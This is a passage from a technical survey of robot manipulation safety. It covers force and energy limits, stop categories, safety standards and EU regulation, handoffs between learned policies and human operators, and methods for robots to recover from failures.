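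If the entire energy budget E goes into compressing something of stiffness k, the force peaks at √(2kE). For a hand, a budget of 0.5 J gives a peak force of 274 N, just within the transient limit. If the hand is trapped, the limit is 140 N, which allows only 0.13 J.

A budget of 0.5 J is very small for useful work. Pushing a plug 10 mm into its socket against an average of 50 N uses all of it, as does wiping a table for 5 cm against 10 N of friction. The designer can refill the energy tank steadily, and 2 W is enough to wipe at 0.2 m/s, but a faulty policy can then also deliver another 2 J every second. Capping the energy stored in the tank limits how much the policy can release at once. The refill rate has to suit the task, because wiping needs far more energy than holding a cup.

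Energy limits also need to be backed by force limits, because a force controller could squeeze a trapped hand at 150 N after moving only 2 mm and spending 0.15 J. Zhang and colleagues recommend combining energy limits with explicit bounds on force, its rate of change and its *impulse* (the force added up over time). They also describe energy tanks as protection against delays and unmodelled softness, which can otherwise make the force grow uncontrollably.

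### Three ways to stop a machine

The standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, defines three stop categories:

- Category 0 removes power from the motors immediately.
- Category 1 brakes the machine under control and then removes the power.
- Category 2 brakes the machine under control and leaves the power on.

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. On most robot arms, removing power also engages mechanical brakes, so the arm freezes in place. What happens next depends on what the arm was pressing on or holding up.

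After stopping, a robot can *hold* its position, *yield* so that outside forces can move it, or *retract*. The table below gives the likely result in five cases.

| Case | Hold | Yield | Retract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand clamped against a table | keeps squeezing | lets the person pull free | works if the arm backs out the way it came |
| Tool inside tissue | tears tissue if the patient moves | safe if the tool can't sink deeper | may tear tissue or start bleeding |
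| Cup of hot liquid | safe after gentle braking | spills | safe only if slow and level |
| Part pressed against a spring | safe while the grip lasts | part flies off | safe only if slow |
| Balancing humanoid | safe while it can balance | falls | may work if the floor behind is clear |

A clamped hand is the clearest example of why stopping is not always safe. If the arm has compressed the hand by 2 mm, the force is 150 N, and locked brakes maintain it. Backing off by 1 mm halves the force.

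Suppose a robot arm stops with its tool in tissue, and breathing moves the tissue by 10 mm. If the arm holds its position with a stiffness of 2,000 N/m, it could pull on the tissue with up to 20 N. At 50 N/m, it would pull with at most 0.5 N. A soft hold is therefore better than a rigid one. It is also better than withdrawing the tool, a decision that should be left to a surgeon.

A cup 8 cm wide, filled to 1 cm below the rim, spills under steady braking at more than about 2.5 m/s², because the slope of the liquid's surface equals the deceleration divided by gravity. Sudden braking makes the liquid rise roughly twice as far, so the safe limit is nearer 1.2 m/s². At that limit, stopping from 0.5 m/s takes 0.4 s and 10 cm. This rules out a category 0 stop, and the alarm has to come while the cup is still at least 10 cm from anyone.

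A spring with a stiffness of 5,000 N/m stores 1 J when compressed by 20 mm. If the gripper lets go, the spring could launch a 50 g part at over 6 m/s. The gripper must therefore keep its grip without power, and the arm should let the spring extend slowly.

### When to hold, yield or retract

These cases follow from a simple force balance. Let F₀ be the contact force at the stop, K the stiffness with which the arm holds its position, k the stiffness of the contact, and d the furthest that the person or object may still move towards the arm. The force can then grow to

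F₀ + d · Kk/(K + k).

Holding is acceptable if this stays below the limit for sustained contact. The clamped hand fails this test even when d = 0. The tissue fails it only when K is large, so lowering K is enough to make holding acceptable.

If holding fails the test, the robot should yield, unless it is supporting something that would then move dangerously, such as a cup, a compressed spring or its own body. In that case it has to retract slowly and under control to reduce the force. Retracting requires a path known to be free and a tool that isn't hooked or stuck. If the path isn't known to be free, the best remaining choice is usually to hold as softly as the load allows and call a person.

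With impedance control, a robot arm can be stiff in some directions and soft in others. For example, an arm carrying hot soup can resist tilting but yield to a sideways push.

Unlike the force limit, this choice requires knowledge of the task. Engineers can make it in advance, by assigning a fallback to each phase of the work and letting simple logic look it up. As with phase-dependent alarm thresholds, this works only if the software identifies the phase correctly. (Whether the robot may try again afterwards is a question of recovery.)

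### Robots that fall when they stop

A balancing humanoid has no safe category 0 stop. If a 60 kg robot falls and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 m, it releases about 470 J. The transient limit for the chest corresponds to a collision energy of 1.6 J. Only part of the 470 J would reach any one person, but about 0.3% of it would be enough to reach that limit. The robot needs power to step, kneel or sit down before power is cut, so category 1 is the natural choice if it has enough battery charge, time and clear floor.

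Existing standards do not resolve this problem. IEEE (2025) observed that most assume a robot is fixed in place or stable when still. BSI, the British standards body, explains that for industrial sites, the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot moving around, and the standard for service robots does not apply.

A new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill the gap, but according to ISO it was still a committee draft in mid-2026. It covers robots with legs or wheels that could become unstable without power. Carole Franklin, standards director at the American trade association A3, told ZDNet Korea (2026) that publication is planned for about May 2028. The draft applies only to workplaces closed to the public, so it does not cover a humanoid that helps someone out of bed at home. A second part will deal with how companies integrate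 such robots into their applications.

### What a performance level measures

A force limit can't protect anyone if its sensor or circuit has failed. ISO 13849, the standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, grades the reliability of such safety functions in *performance levels* from a to e. Each level covers a range of average rates of dangerous failures, meaning failures that leave the function unable to act when needed. Level a allows up to one dangerous failure per 10,000 hours, level d up to one per million hours, and level e up to one per ten million hours. IBF Solutions gives level b as the usual requirement for Class I robots.

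Suppose 500 arms each run for 4,000 hours a year. At the highest failure rate that level d allows, their force-limiting functions would have two dangerous failures a year in total. Each failure would cause harm only if the robot exceeded its force limit before someone found the fault.

These rates cover faults in the equipment, but not wrong judgements by a learned model on working hardware. For example, a camera-based detector might miss 1% of hands that enter the robot's path. If two hands enter every hour, it makes 0.02 dangerous errors an hour, which is 20,000 times the limit for level d, even though no component has failed. ISO 13849 addresses software mistakes through requirements for design and testing, but meeting them doesn't establish how often a neural network will misread a scene.

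Mantis Robotics (2026) announced that an arm with a top speed of 10 m/s, which detects nearby objects and adjusts its speed, had been certified with all its safety features at level d. The announcement does not include how often the arm fails to detect a person, and that rate cannot be worked out from the level alone. The certificate may well be justified, but readers could easily confuse the level with the detection failure rate.

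A learned monitor can run above a certified force limit without weakening it, as long as the limit is independent of the monitor and overrides it. If the monitor can adjust the limit, its recognition becomes part of the safety function. For example, it might identify an object as a stiff plug and raise the permitted force from 30 N to 60 N. If the object is actually a finger, the certified circuit will allow up to 60 N on it.

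### European law on safety components that learn

The EU's Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, will apply from 20 January 2027 (EUROGIP, *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, 2026). Some older documents give 14 January, a mistake the EU corrected within days of publication (IBF Solutions, *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*).

The regulation requires an independent body to assess six categories of machinery. According to a European Parliament summary, these include safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning.

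A network that stops learning before it leaves the factory may still count as self-evolving. Intertek (2025), a company that sells certification, argues that most trained models do, because their behaviour evolved during training and is hard to predict in operation. The preamble of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) can be read either way. It justifies the rule by the opacity of such systems and their dependence on data, and a frozen network is just as opaque and dependent on data. But it also exempts software "incapable of learning or evolving" that only carries out programmed functions, and a frozen network no longer learns. Intertek's reading fits the purpose of the rule better, but the word "self-evolving" favours the narrower reading. A manufacturer that relies on a frozen network to protect people would be unwise to assume that it is exempt.

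In July 2026, the EU removed machinery from the direct scope of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, manufacturers can use standards developed under the AI Act to show that they comply.

Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects that this leaves workers without AI-specific legal protection for about two years, since a voluntary standard cannot replace a legal duty. EUROGIP in effect replies that the aim is to move the obligations rather than abolish them, and that the general health and safety requirements still apply. There is a gap for duties such as data governance, but from January 2027 independent assessment will already cover learned safety components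 that count as self-evolving.

The same reform clarified which monitors the EU AI Act treats as safety components. The official text includes AI systems whose failure would endanger health and safety, and excludes those used only for quality control or convenience. A monitor that checks whether a plug is fully seated could therefore fall outside the definition, while a similar network that must stop the arm before it crushes a hand would fall within it.

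## Handing control to a human and back

A robot holding still against a jammed plug needs someone to free it, usually by remote control. The handoff has five stages: someone or something decides that the robot needs help, an alert gets the person's attention, authority over the arm passes to the person, the person acts, and control returns to the policy. Any stage can go wrong. The operator may miss a prompt alarm while watching another robot, the arm may lurch at takeover, or the policy may resume and push the plug back into the same jam. Kim and colleagues list intervention triggered by a robot's own uncertainty among the parts of safe manipulation that are still immature.

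Researchers often build handoff systems to record people's corrections and retrain the policy on them. The success rates they report therefore mostly measure how well the retrained policy works alone, not how often a person rescued a failing run.

### Why the arm can jump at the switch

Operators control an arm by moving a device that the arm copies, such as a small second arm (the *leader*), a virtual-reality controller or a sensor glove. When the operator takes over, the arm's target jumps from the policy's last command to the device's current position. If the arm is in contact with something, the contact force jumps too. For the soft arm in the plug example, the controller and contact have a combined stiffness of about 1,800 N/m, so the arm presses with 18 N when the policy's target lies 10 mm past the surface. If the operator's device sets a target 30 mm further forward, the force rises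 to 72 N.

Matching the device to the arm's measured position doesn't solve this. The surface has stopped the arm after about 1 mm, so a target at that position would cut the force from 18 N to less than 2 N. That could loosen a plug, and a cup squeezed between two hands would fall. The new target has to continue from the old *command*, which includes the push. *EgoWild2Dex* (2026) does this by freezing the robot's command at the moment of takeover, t₀, and adding only the operator's later movement:

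command(t) = command(t₀) + [operator(t) − operator(t₀)].

The bracket is zero at t₀, so neither the target nor the force changes until the operator moves.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Hand-in-the-Loop*, measured the jump in the hand command when an operator takes over a robot with two arms and two many-jointed hands. Operators wearing sensor gloves took over while the robot held a drill or a bread clip, 30 times for each task and method. Switching directly to the operator's hand pose often made the robot drop the tool or release the drill's trigger. A relative method, which copies only the changes in the operator's fingertip positions, reduced the average jump by 99.8% for the clip and 99% for the drill. This method makes the initial jump nearly zero by design, so the stable grasp in nearly all trials is better evidence that it works.

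Once in control, operators using the relative method picked up and placed small parts faster than with direct control (43 s against 53 s on average) and needed 1 retry instead of 8 over ten trials. But they had more trouble with fine control, managing to press the drill's trigger in only 8 of 10 trials, compared with 10 of 10 with direct control.

### Alignment, blending and force feedback

A leader arm can stay aligned with the working arm the whole time. *AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) sends the policy's commands to both the leader and working arms, so the leader is already in the right pose when an operator takes hold of it. *KUKAloha* (2026) applies a small torque that pulls the leader towards the working arm's posture.

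Gloves and motion-capture suits can't move the operator's body to match the robot's pose, so the operator has to do it. In *ROVE* (2026), a system for humanoids from XPENG Robotics, a supervisor pauses the policy while the operator looks through a headset and imitates the robot's pose. A filter then smooths any remaining difference. *EgoWild2Dex* lets control switch only when the differences in arm pose and hand command are both within fixed tolerances.

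Another remedy is to blend the two commands. *I3L* (2026) moves from the policy's command to the operator's over 2 s:

command = (1 − t/2) · policy + (t/2) · operator.

In the example with the 30 mm difference, the force would still climb from 18 N to 72 N, but over 2 s instead of at once. Blending therefore helps only if the operator notices the rising force and pulls back. *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) also blends the hand command over 2 s, but aligns the poses first, partly so that the movements needed to synchronise them are not recorded in the training data as part of the correction.

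Force feedback lets the operator feel the contact. In *TriPilot-FF* (2026), the working arm follows the leader stiffly, while a softer controller on the leader reproduces the contact forces. The system calculates these forces from the working arm's joint torques after subtracting the effect of gravity. *PAPRLE (Plug-And-Play Robotic Limb Environment)* (2025) pushes back in proportion to the gap between leader and follower. When an operator keeps squeezing an object that the gripper has already closed on, the gap grows, and the growing resistance makes the operator stop. This requires no force sensor, but the operator also feels resistance when the robot merely lags behind a fast movement. Feedback that begins abruptly at the switch could push the operator's hand, so it is safer to start it before the switch or increase it gradually.

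Returning control to the policy can also cause a jump, and by then the policy's last plan is out of date. If the robot carried out 25 leftover actions of 50 ms each, it would spend 1.25 s following a plan made before the person changed the scene. *I3L* discards pending plans at both switches and makes the robot hold its position until a new plan arrives. If the policy takes 387 ms to plan, the arm must hold safely for at least that long, perhaps while still pressing on something.

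### From human-gated to robot-gated switching

The methods for deciding when to switch control between the robot and a human come from research on imitation learning. A policy trained only on good demonstrations has no examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. If it makes a mistake with probability 0.001 at each of 300 steps, and one mistake ruins the rest of the run, it loses about 45 steps per run on average. If it could recover from each mistake within one step, it would lose only 0.3 steps. DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011, addresses this by letting the policy act and asking an expert for the right action in the states the policy reaches.

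Labelling every state is a lot of work, and awkward for a person who isn't controlling the robot. In HG-DAgger (*human-gated* DAgger, 2019), the person watches, takes over when they see fit, and decides when to give control back. This removes the need for a monitor but requires the person's constant attention. If a policy fails once in 200 plug insertions of 43 s each, the person watches for almost two and a half hours per failure.

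In *robot-gated* methods, the robot rather than the person decides when to request help. LazyDAgger (2021) bases this decision on how much the policy's actions differ from the expert's. ThriftyDAgger (2021) requests help when a state is novel or success looks unlikely, and sets its thresholds to fit a budget for interventions. RND-DAgger (2025) uses the same kind of novelty score as FIPER. If the signal used for this decision is poor, the robot either misses failures or calls the operator constantly.

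### Separate thresholds for taking and returning control

AutoIntervene decides both when to hand control to a human and when to return it to the robot. For every moment of the successful training runs, Tang and Zhi store the encoded images from three cameras and the next 40 recorded actions. During operation, the monitor finds up to 16 stored moments that look most like the present one and computes two scores.

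*Visual support* is the similarity between present and stored images. The monitor takes it from the worst-matching camera so that a good match in one view can't hide a mismatch in another. *Action risk* is the distance between the planned and recorded actions, relative to their normal spread. For example, if the plan puts a hand at 10 mm and then 12 mm, a stored run might have it at 10 mm and then 16 mm. With a normal spread of 2 mm, the distance is √(0² + 2²) = 2. For each arm, the monitor averages each score over the three stored moments with the most similar actions. It then uses the scores of the arm with the higher risk.

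The thresholds come from six successful runs that were not used for training. The policy loses control when, at two consecutive checks, visual support is in the lowest 5% of normal scores or action risk is in the highest 5%. It regains control only after both measures are outside the worst 30% at two consecutive checks. The stricter condition for returning prevents control from switching rapidly back and forth.

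While the policy is in control, the monitor compares the scene only with a short window of upcoming moments in each selected run, and this window never moves backwards. The monitor searches the whole memory when the operator is in control, because the operator may have completed part of the task or undone it.

The forward-moving windows help the monitor detect a missed grasp that many other detectors fail to catch. Tang and Zhi lowered an object so that it looked much the same to the cameras but the gripper closed above it. As the robot kept trying, the windows reached the end of the stored runs, which the monitor treats as a rejection, so the moving windows in effect put a time limit on the task. The monitor called the operator in all ten runs, but in only three when the windows were fixed in place.

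### What the nine tasks measured

Tang and Zhi tested AutoIntervene with two arms on nine real tasks, including disassembling a pegged object, folding and bagging towels, and packing a box with a lid. The main comparison used seven of these tasks. For each, they trained a policy on 30 demonstrations, then ran two rounds of supervised operation and retraining, keeping the operator's corrections from five successful runs per round. They repeated this with an operator who manually switched control in both directions. The table gives the final policies' success rate without help, averaged over the seven tasks with 25 runs each, and the extra time a person spent controlling the robot.

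| Training data | Success | Extra operator time per task |
|---|---|---|
| 30 demonstrations | 30.9% | none |
| 10 more full demonstrations | 56.0% | 466 s |
| Corrections, manual switching | 68.6% | 180 s |
| Corrections, AutoIntervene | 80.0% | 123 s |

Corrections were clearly a better use of the operator's time than more demonstrations. The advantage over manual switching was less consistent. Manual switching did better in two tasks, though by only one run in 25 each, and took less operator time in one. Tang and Zhi suggest that people keep control too long, so their corrections include stretches the policy could already handle, which dilute the training. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it separately. With corrections from only ten runs per task, the results may also depend on which failures occurred.

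On the other two tasks, which were longer, success rose after three rounds from 28% to 88% for packing two towels in a box and from 8% to 48% for bagging towels and a cable. On the towel-packing task, policies that used two other methods to generate actions improved by similar amounts.

A smaller experiment tested the handoff. In ten runs, the researchers moved a box 5 cm as the robot was about to open it, and in ten others they left the box alone. A switch to the operator counted as correct if it came after the box moved and no later than 3 s after the failed grasp. A switch back to the robot counted as correct if it came after the operator had put the box back and guided the gripper to the lid. For comparison, Tang and Zhi adapted LazyDAgger and RND-DAgger to their robot.

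| Monitor | To operator: recall / precision | Back to policy: recall / precision | Undisturbed runs interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoIntervene | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0 of 10 |
| Without visual support | 0.00 / none | none | 0 of 10 |
| Without action risk | 0.90 / 1.00 | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0 of 10 |
| LazyDAgger, adapted | 0.40 / 1.00 | 0.00 / none | 8 of 10 |
| RND-DAgger, adapted, short wait | 0.80 / 0.16 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 9 of 10 |
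| RND-DAgger, adapted, long wait | 0.80 / 0.16 | 0.75 / 0.12 | 9 of 10 |

RND-DAgger uses the same threshold to hand control to the operator and to return it to the policy, so a small rise in its score just after a return immediately gives control back to the operator. LazyDAgger tends to keep the operator in control because the policy's actions still differ from the operator's during the recovery. Visual support was essential for detecting the moved box, and action risk was essential for avoiding returning control too early.

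The perfect scores come from little data and one kind of disturbance, which was plainly visible. A monitor that interrupts a quarter of undisturbed runs would still have about a 6% chance of interrupting none of ten. AutoIntervene also doesn't use force measurements to compute its scores, so, like RC-NF, it could miss a jammed plug.

### When people step in, and how well they correct

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) examined what makes people intervene. Eight participants supervised a simulated robot as it learned three manipulation tasks, giving 24 runs and about 40,000 time steps under human control. For each task, the researchers trained a reference policy and a value function V, which estimates the prospects of success from a given state.

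People tended to step in when the robot had made little recent progress, measured as V(t) − V(t − k), the change in V over the last k steps. The robot's current action was about as good at those moments as at other times. For example, if V rises from 0.2 to 0.4 and then stays there, people tend to take over even though the robot may be doing nothing obviously wrong. Teegavarapu and colleagues model this with one probability of intervening when progress is below a threshold and another when it is above. In simulations with this model, six learning methods ranked in the same order as with real people. The researchers had tuned the model's settings on human data, which makes the match less surprising.

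People are therefore fairly good at noticing endless retries, but on a jammed plug they may wait for progress to stall while the arm keeps pressing. Their corrections were also worse than both ordinary demonstrations and the reference policy's actions. Some corrections simply followed a different strategy, such as grasping an object from the other side. *Q-OIL* gives the learning robot a small bonus for trying what the person did, so it can learn from the correction without treating it as the right answer.

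Poor corrections matter most just after a takeover. *ROVE* reports that even skilled operators of a humanoid hesitate, pull back a hand, or spend time adapting to the robot's pose. Retraining a policy on all of these corrections, as HG-DAgger does, made it worse at both erasing a whiteboard and putting bread in a toaster, and the policy often hesitated too. *ROVE* marks the point where the operator has finished adapting and does not count the adaptation phase as recovery. On the whiteboard task, moving that mark to the start of the takeover lowered success from 65% to 50%, a difference of three runs in 20.

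Experience also affects when people step in. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) studied 27 people supervising a simulated robot as it explored tunnels. Novices intervened earlier, while experienced operators waited longer for the robot to free itself and acted closer to the planned failure. The analysis treats all 108 interventions as independent although each person supplied four, so the difference is probably less certain than it appears. Experts' patience could be a disadvantage in contact tasks, because an arm that keeps pushing may break something, while a robot stuck in a tunnel can usually wait.

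### Learning when to ask

An alert is useful only if the robot can't manage alone and the person can help. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a help-request policy on both conditions. They studied exploration missions in which a person helps the robot by placing waypoints on a map, so the work covers navigation rather than physical contact.

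The policy learned from 134 recorded simulation episodes to estimate the long-term reward of asking and of carrying on. Two further outputs predict how much progress the robot will make alone and how much a person's help would add. The reward for a request followed by useful help is

1 + 10 / (1 + e^(−Δ)),

where Δ is the newly explored area. With Δ = 2 m² this gives 9.8, and even a very small gain gives about 6, compared with 1 for a step of progress without help. An alert costs a point if nobody intervenes and the robot makes progress anyway.

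Twenty participants, mostly novices, then supervised a real four-legged Spot robot in three 10-minute missions each. They also had to check the objects the robot detected, which divided their attention. In one mission there were no alerts. In another, a fixed rule raised an alert when the robot had barely moved for 12 s or explored nothing new for 10 s.

| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
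|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per mission | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by useful help | none | 47% | 63% |
| Time from alert to renewed progress | none | 14.0 s | 11.0 s |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

Participants found supervision most demanding when they got no alerts and had to keep watching the robot themselves. Several said alerts helped most when they were busy with the other task. This supports robot-gated switching for people with divided attention, though the missions lasted ten minutes, which is too short to test how well people stay vigilant over a shift.

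The recovery times are only a rough guide to how long a handoff takes, because they include the person's reaction, the choice of a waypoint and the robot's own movement. The difference between 14 and 11 s was not statistically significant, and the standard deviations were above 10 s, so some recoveries took far longer. An operator who has to align a glove with a robot hand may well need more time than someone clicking on a map.

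### One operator for several robots

Robot-gated switching lets one person supervise several robots. In *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two people supervised twelve robots. One walked among the robots, reset their workspaces and triggered takeovers with a portable keyboard, while the other stayed at a remote-control station and controlled the robots during takeovers. A small model trained on the first person's decisions could also request a takeover. The remote operator doesn't have to walk between robots or reset workspaces, but two robots can still need that operator at once.

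*Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates an operator's workload as

ρ = N · T_int / T_auto,

where N is the number of robots, T_int the time spent helping one robot, and T_auto the time that robot runs. In its test-tube task, 42 s of help during 1,365 s of operation would keep one operator busy 31% of the time with ten robots. The paper stresses that these are averages extrapolated from a single robot, and don't limit how long a robot might wait.

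A simple queueing model can estimate the wait. If calls arrive at random, one operator answers them in order, and the time S per call varies randomly around its average (with an exponential distribution), the average wait before help begins is

W = ρS / (1 − ρ),

and the share of calls that wait longer than t is ρe^(−(1−ρ)t/S).

Suppose each robot inserts plugs continuously, at 43 s per run. Its monitor is the one from the earlier calibration example, which raises 1,090 alarms in 20,000 runs, only 95 of them real. Each call takes 30 s.

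| Robots | False-alarm rate | Operator busy | Average wait | Calls waiting over a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 19% | 7 s | 4% |
| 10 | 5% | 38% | 18 s | 11% |
| 20 | 5% | 76% | 95 s | 47% |
| 20 | 0.5% | 14% | 5 s | 2% |

Doubling the number of robots from 10 to 20 makes the average wait for the operator five times as long. Most of the operator's workload comes from false alarms. With ten robots, real failures alone would keep the operator busy only about 3% of the time. A monitor that raises fewer false alarms may therefore shorten response times more than a second operator would.

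The model slightly overestimates waiting times at high load, because a robot that is already waiting makes no new calls. More importantly, it underestimates them when calls are not independent, which is often the case. A batch of slightly narrow sockets or a change in the lighting could make all 20 robots call for help within a minute. With 30 s per call, the last one would then wait nine and a half minutes.

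### Failures too fast for a person

Human handoff is too slow to rescue a contact that fails in 50 ms. In the stiff plug insertion, the force would reach 50 N in that time. AutoIntervene checks the policy five times a second and needs two rejections in a row, so it switches at least 200 ms after the first rejection. MAIA predicts failures, but its median warning of about 0.9 s is still far too short for a person who needs around 11 s.

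The usual argument for handoff is that a force limit or a shield can stop a fast failure within milliseconds and bring the arm into a safe hold, so the person doesn't have to. The person then takes over a situation that has stopped changing. Other failures are slow from the start, such as repeated missed grasps, a towel folded the wrong way or a cloth that wipes just above the board. For these, a wait of 20 s delays the task but usually does no other harm.

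This reply is convincing wherever a safe hold exists, but the handoff is then only as safe as the hold. The hold has to last through the longest likely wait for an operator and the first few seconds of control, when the operator may hesitate. A robot can hold a plug against its socket at low force for minutes. Where no hold is safe, as with the clamped hand or a humanoid losing its balance, the robot has to release the pressure or reach a stable posture by itself before it calls anyone.

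## Recovering without human help

*Recovery* means returning to a state from which the robot can complete its task. *RecoveryChaining* (Vats, Jha and colleagues, 2024) uses this goal, requiring the recovery policy to reach a state from which the robot's ordinary controllers can finish. Safety requires only that nobody gets hurt and nothing breaks. A robot that has backed its plug out of a jammed socket may be safe, but it hasn't recovered until it can finish the insertion. A robot that forces a stuck drawer shut on someone's finger completes its task but injures the person. Kim and colleagues include avoiding unrecoverable task states in their definition of safety, but safety and recovery can conflict, so it is clearer to define them separately.

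A *blind retry* repeats the failed action without checking what the failure changed. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) explains that the original strategy often no longer works because objects may have moved or turned, and the arm may be in an awkward pose or near the edge of its reach. In a few of its cases, human operators had to reposition the arm before they could return to the object.

### What makes a state recoverable

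A state is *recoverable* if some sequence of actions would probably bring the robot, without exceeding its limits on force, time or damage, back to a state from which it can finish its task. Recoverability depends on the robot and its surroundings as well as on the failure. For example, a cup beyond the reach of one arm may be within reach of another.

In a simulator, researchers can save a state, let the policy continue from it M times and count the successes, K. The ratio K/M estimates the policy's chance of finishing from that state without help. *Make π0.5 Learn to Call Astra for Reliable Robot Manipulation* (Sun, Li and Tian, 2026) uses this ratio to train a detector that requests help. On a real robot, damage such as a bent pin can make it impossible to restore the same state for another trial, so the robot has to estimate its chance of success indirectly.

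| Failure | Recoverable if | Not recoverable if | Check before continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped cup | it lies intact within reach | it broke or rolled off the table | the gripper holds it upright |
| Bent pin | a spare plug is within reach | the robot has only this plug | the pins are straight |
| Cross-threaded screw | the robot can unscrew it undamaged | the thread is already cut | it turns easily by several turns |
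| Jammed drawer | it slides back and straightens | a runner is bent | it moves freely both ways |

The bent pin is the easiest failure to miss. Lifting the plug back above the socket restores the arm's pose, and the scene may look normal to the cameras, but the next insertion will fail too. With the screw, stopping early matters most, because each further turn in the wrong direction cuts deeper into the thread.

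*REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) models five types of irreversible failure in simulation: an object falls out of reach, a motor burns out, an item lands where neither of two arms can reach it, loose material scatters, or the robot does steps in the wrong order, such as taping a box shut before filling it. The bent pin and the cut thread would need a sixth type, damage to the workpiece.

A robot may be unable to recover from the state that triggered an alarm. *RESETTLE* (2026) describes a controller that makes brief corrections after an alarm. In selected examples, it regrasped a dropped object and freed the arm from local obstructions, but it couldn't resolve an entrapment in a drawer. The controller doesn't check whether a state is recoverable before it acts.

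### Waiting, nudging and starting again

Santhanam and colleagues have the robot try the simplest response first. When their camera-based detector raises an alarm, the robot pauses for 4 to 5 s in case an obstruction goes away. If the alarm persists, the robot shifts its arm by about 2 cm, which also gives the detector a slightly different image in case the alarm was false. If this fails too, the robot starts again from a new position, drawn from a statistical model of starting positions that led to success (45 of them in the door-handle task).

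When people disturbed a Kinova Gen3 arm, it reached the door handle in none of 20 trials without recovery and in 15 of 20 with it. An xArm 6 putting an object in a bowl succeeded in 12 of 25 trials without recovery and in 15 of 25 with it, a gain that could be due to chance. Without disturbances, the xArm 6 had succeeded in 14 of 25.

In the door-handle trials, pausing succeeded in 3 of 48 attempts, shifting in 3 of 45 and restarting in 9 of 42. Restarting succeeded most often, but the robot always tried it last, which gave obstructions more time to go away. In the bowl task, people removed each disturbance after 5 to 8 s, so some restarts may have succeeded mainly because of the delay.

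A 2 cm shift is harmless in free space but not in contact. If a stiff, position-controlled arm tried to shift a plug 2 cm sideways in a socket with a stiffness of 20,000 N/m, the force would be 400 N (20,000 N/m × 0.02 m). Before shifting, the robot has to use the fallback for that phase of the task to reduce the force and withdraw.

### Returning to a checkpoint

*Rewind-IL* (Zheng, Seenivasan and colleagues, 2026) returns the robot to a checkpoint, an earlier stage of the task before anything went wrong. Before the robot starts work, a vision-language model identifies suitable checkpoints in the demonstration videos, such as the moment just after a grasp closes. The policy's encoder turns each checkpoint into a list of numbers. During a run, the system compares the current scene with these lists and considers a checkpoint passed once the similarity has not improved for 30 steps, or one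 second.

The alarm goes off when successive action chunks are too inconsistent with each other. The robot then moves its arm directly to the position it had at the latest checkpoint, discards its old plans and continues from there. If someone has undone part of the task, an earlier checkpoint is usually the best match, so the robot returns to that one instead.

The researchers tested the system with two AgileX Piper arms on six tasks, including folding a towel and putting a wrench in a box. The policy attempted each task 20 times undisturbed and 20 times with a person interfering until a step visibly failed. The table shows average success rates, including those for two versions of the system, one with a different alarm and one with a different response.

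| Alarm and response | Undisturbed | Disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 18.3% |
| Rewind-IL's alarm, backing up only until the alarm clears | 66.7% | 20.8% |
| FAIL-Detect's alarm, return to checkpoint | 74.2% | 67.5% |
| Rewind-IL's alarm, return to checkpoint | 80.0% | 76.7% |

Where the robot returned to mattered far more than which detector it used. When it backed up only until the alarm cleared, it was still on the path that had led to the failure. The towel task was the hardest, with 55% success under disturbance, and in a separate test the detector caught only half of the failures on that task.

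The vision-language model verifies the checkpoint in the demonstration but does not check the scene to which the robot returns. Moving the arm back to its earlier position does not put a displaced cup back. Zheng and colleagues leave checking the scene before recovery to future work. *Recova* (2026) uses an AI agent to guide the recovery and includes visual checks that the robot has restored the scene.

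The direct return path also requires free space. If a plug is halfway into its socket, a robot taking that path could pull the plug sideways and bend the pins. For cluttered workspaces, Zheng and colleagues suggest replaying the latest movements in reverse, which would also draw the plug out the way it went in.

### Pausing until the way is clear

If someone knocks over the rack while a robot is holding a cup, the robot doesn't need to go back to a checkpoint. *PATCH* (Zhou, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that pauses the arm, keeps its grip and its place in the task, and finds someone or something to clear the way.

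The monitor uses the planned action chunk to find which part of the overhead camera image the arm will pass through. It predicts how that area should look during the movement and adds up changes that the robot's own motion doesn't explain. A hand that passes through briefly adds little to this total, but an obstacle that stays there raises it enough to pause the robot. The system then checks for help in a fixed order, starting with a recovery skill of the paused robot, provided that using it wouldn't disturb the held object, then another robot within reach, and finally a person. The original policy resumes once the area has stayed clear for a set number of images.

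In the tests, one Piper arm folded a towel while another placed a cup on a rack. The researchers put an obstacle in the first arm's way or knocked over the rack, and the other arm cleared the obstacle or set the rack upright. Each of three monitors controlled the same recovery system in 20 trials.

| Monitor | Detected the disturbance | Resumed correctly | Finished the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to FIPER | 16 | 7 | 6 |
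| Vision-language model | 17 | 4 | 3 |
| PATCH | 18 | 18 | 17 |

All three monitors detected most disturbances, so the large difference in the number of tasks finished comes from how well they determined when to resume. The detector similar to FIPER often failed to detect that the obstacle had gone. The vision-language model took 2.85 s per decision, which was sometimes too slow to prevent contact.

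PATCH relies mainly on visual evidence. It also checks the joint motors' effort to avoid resuming while the arm is pressing hard, but a pin can still be bent when the path is clear and motor effort is low.

### Learning new repairs

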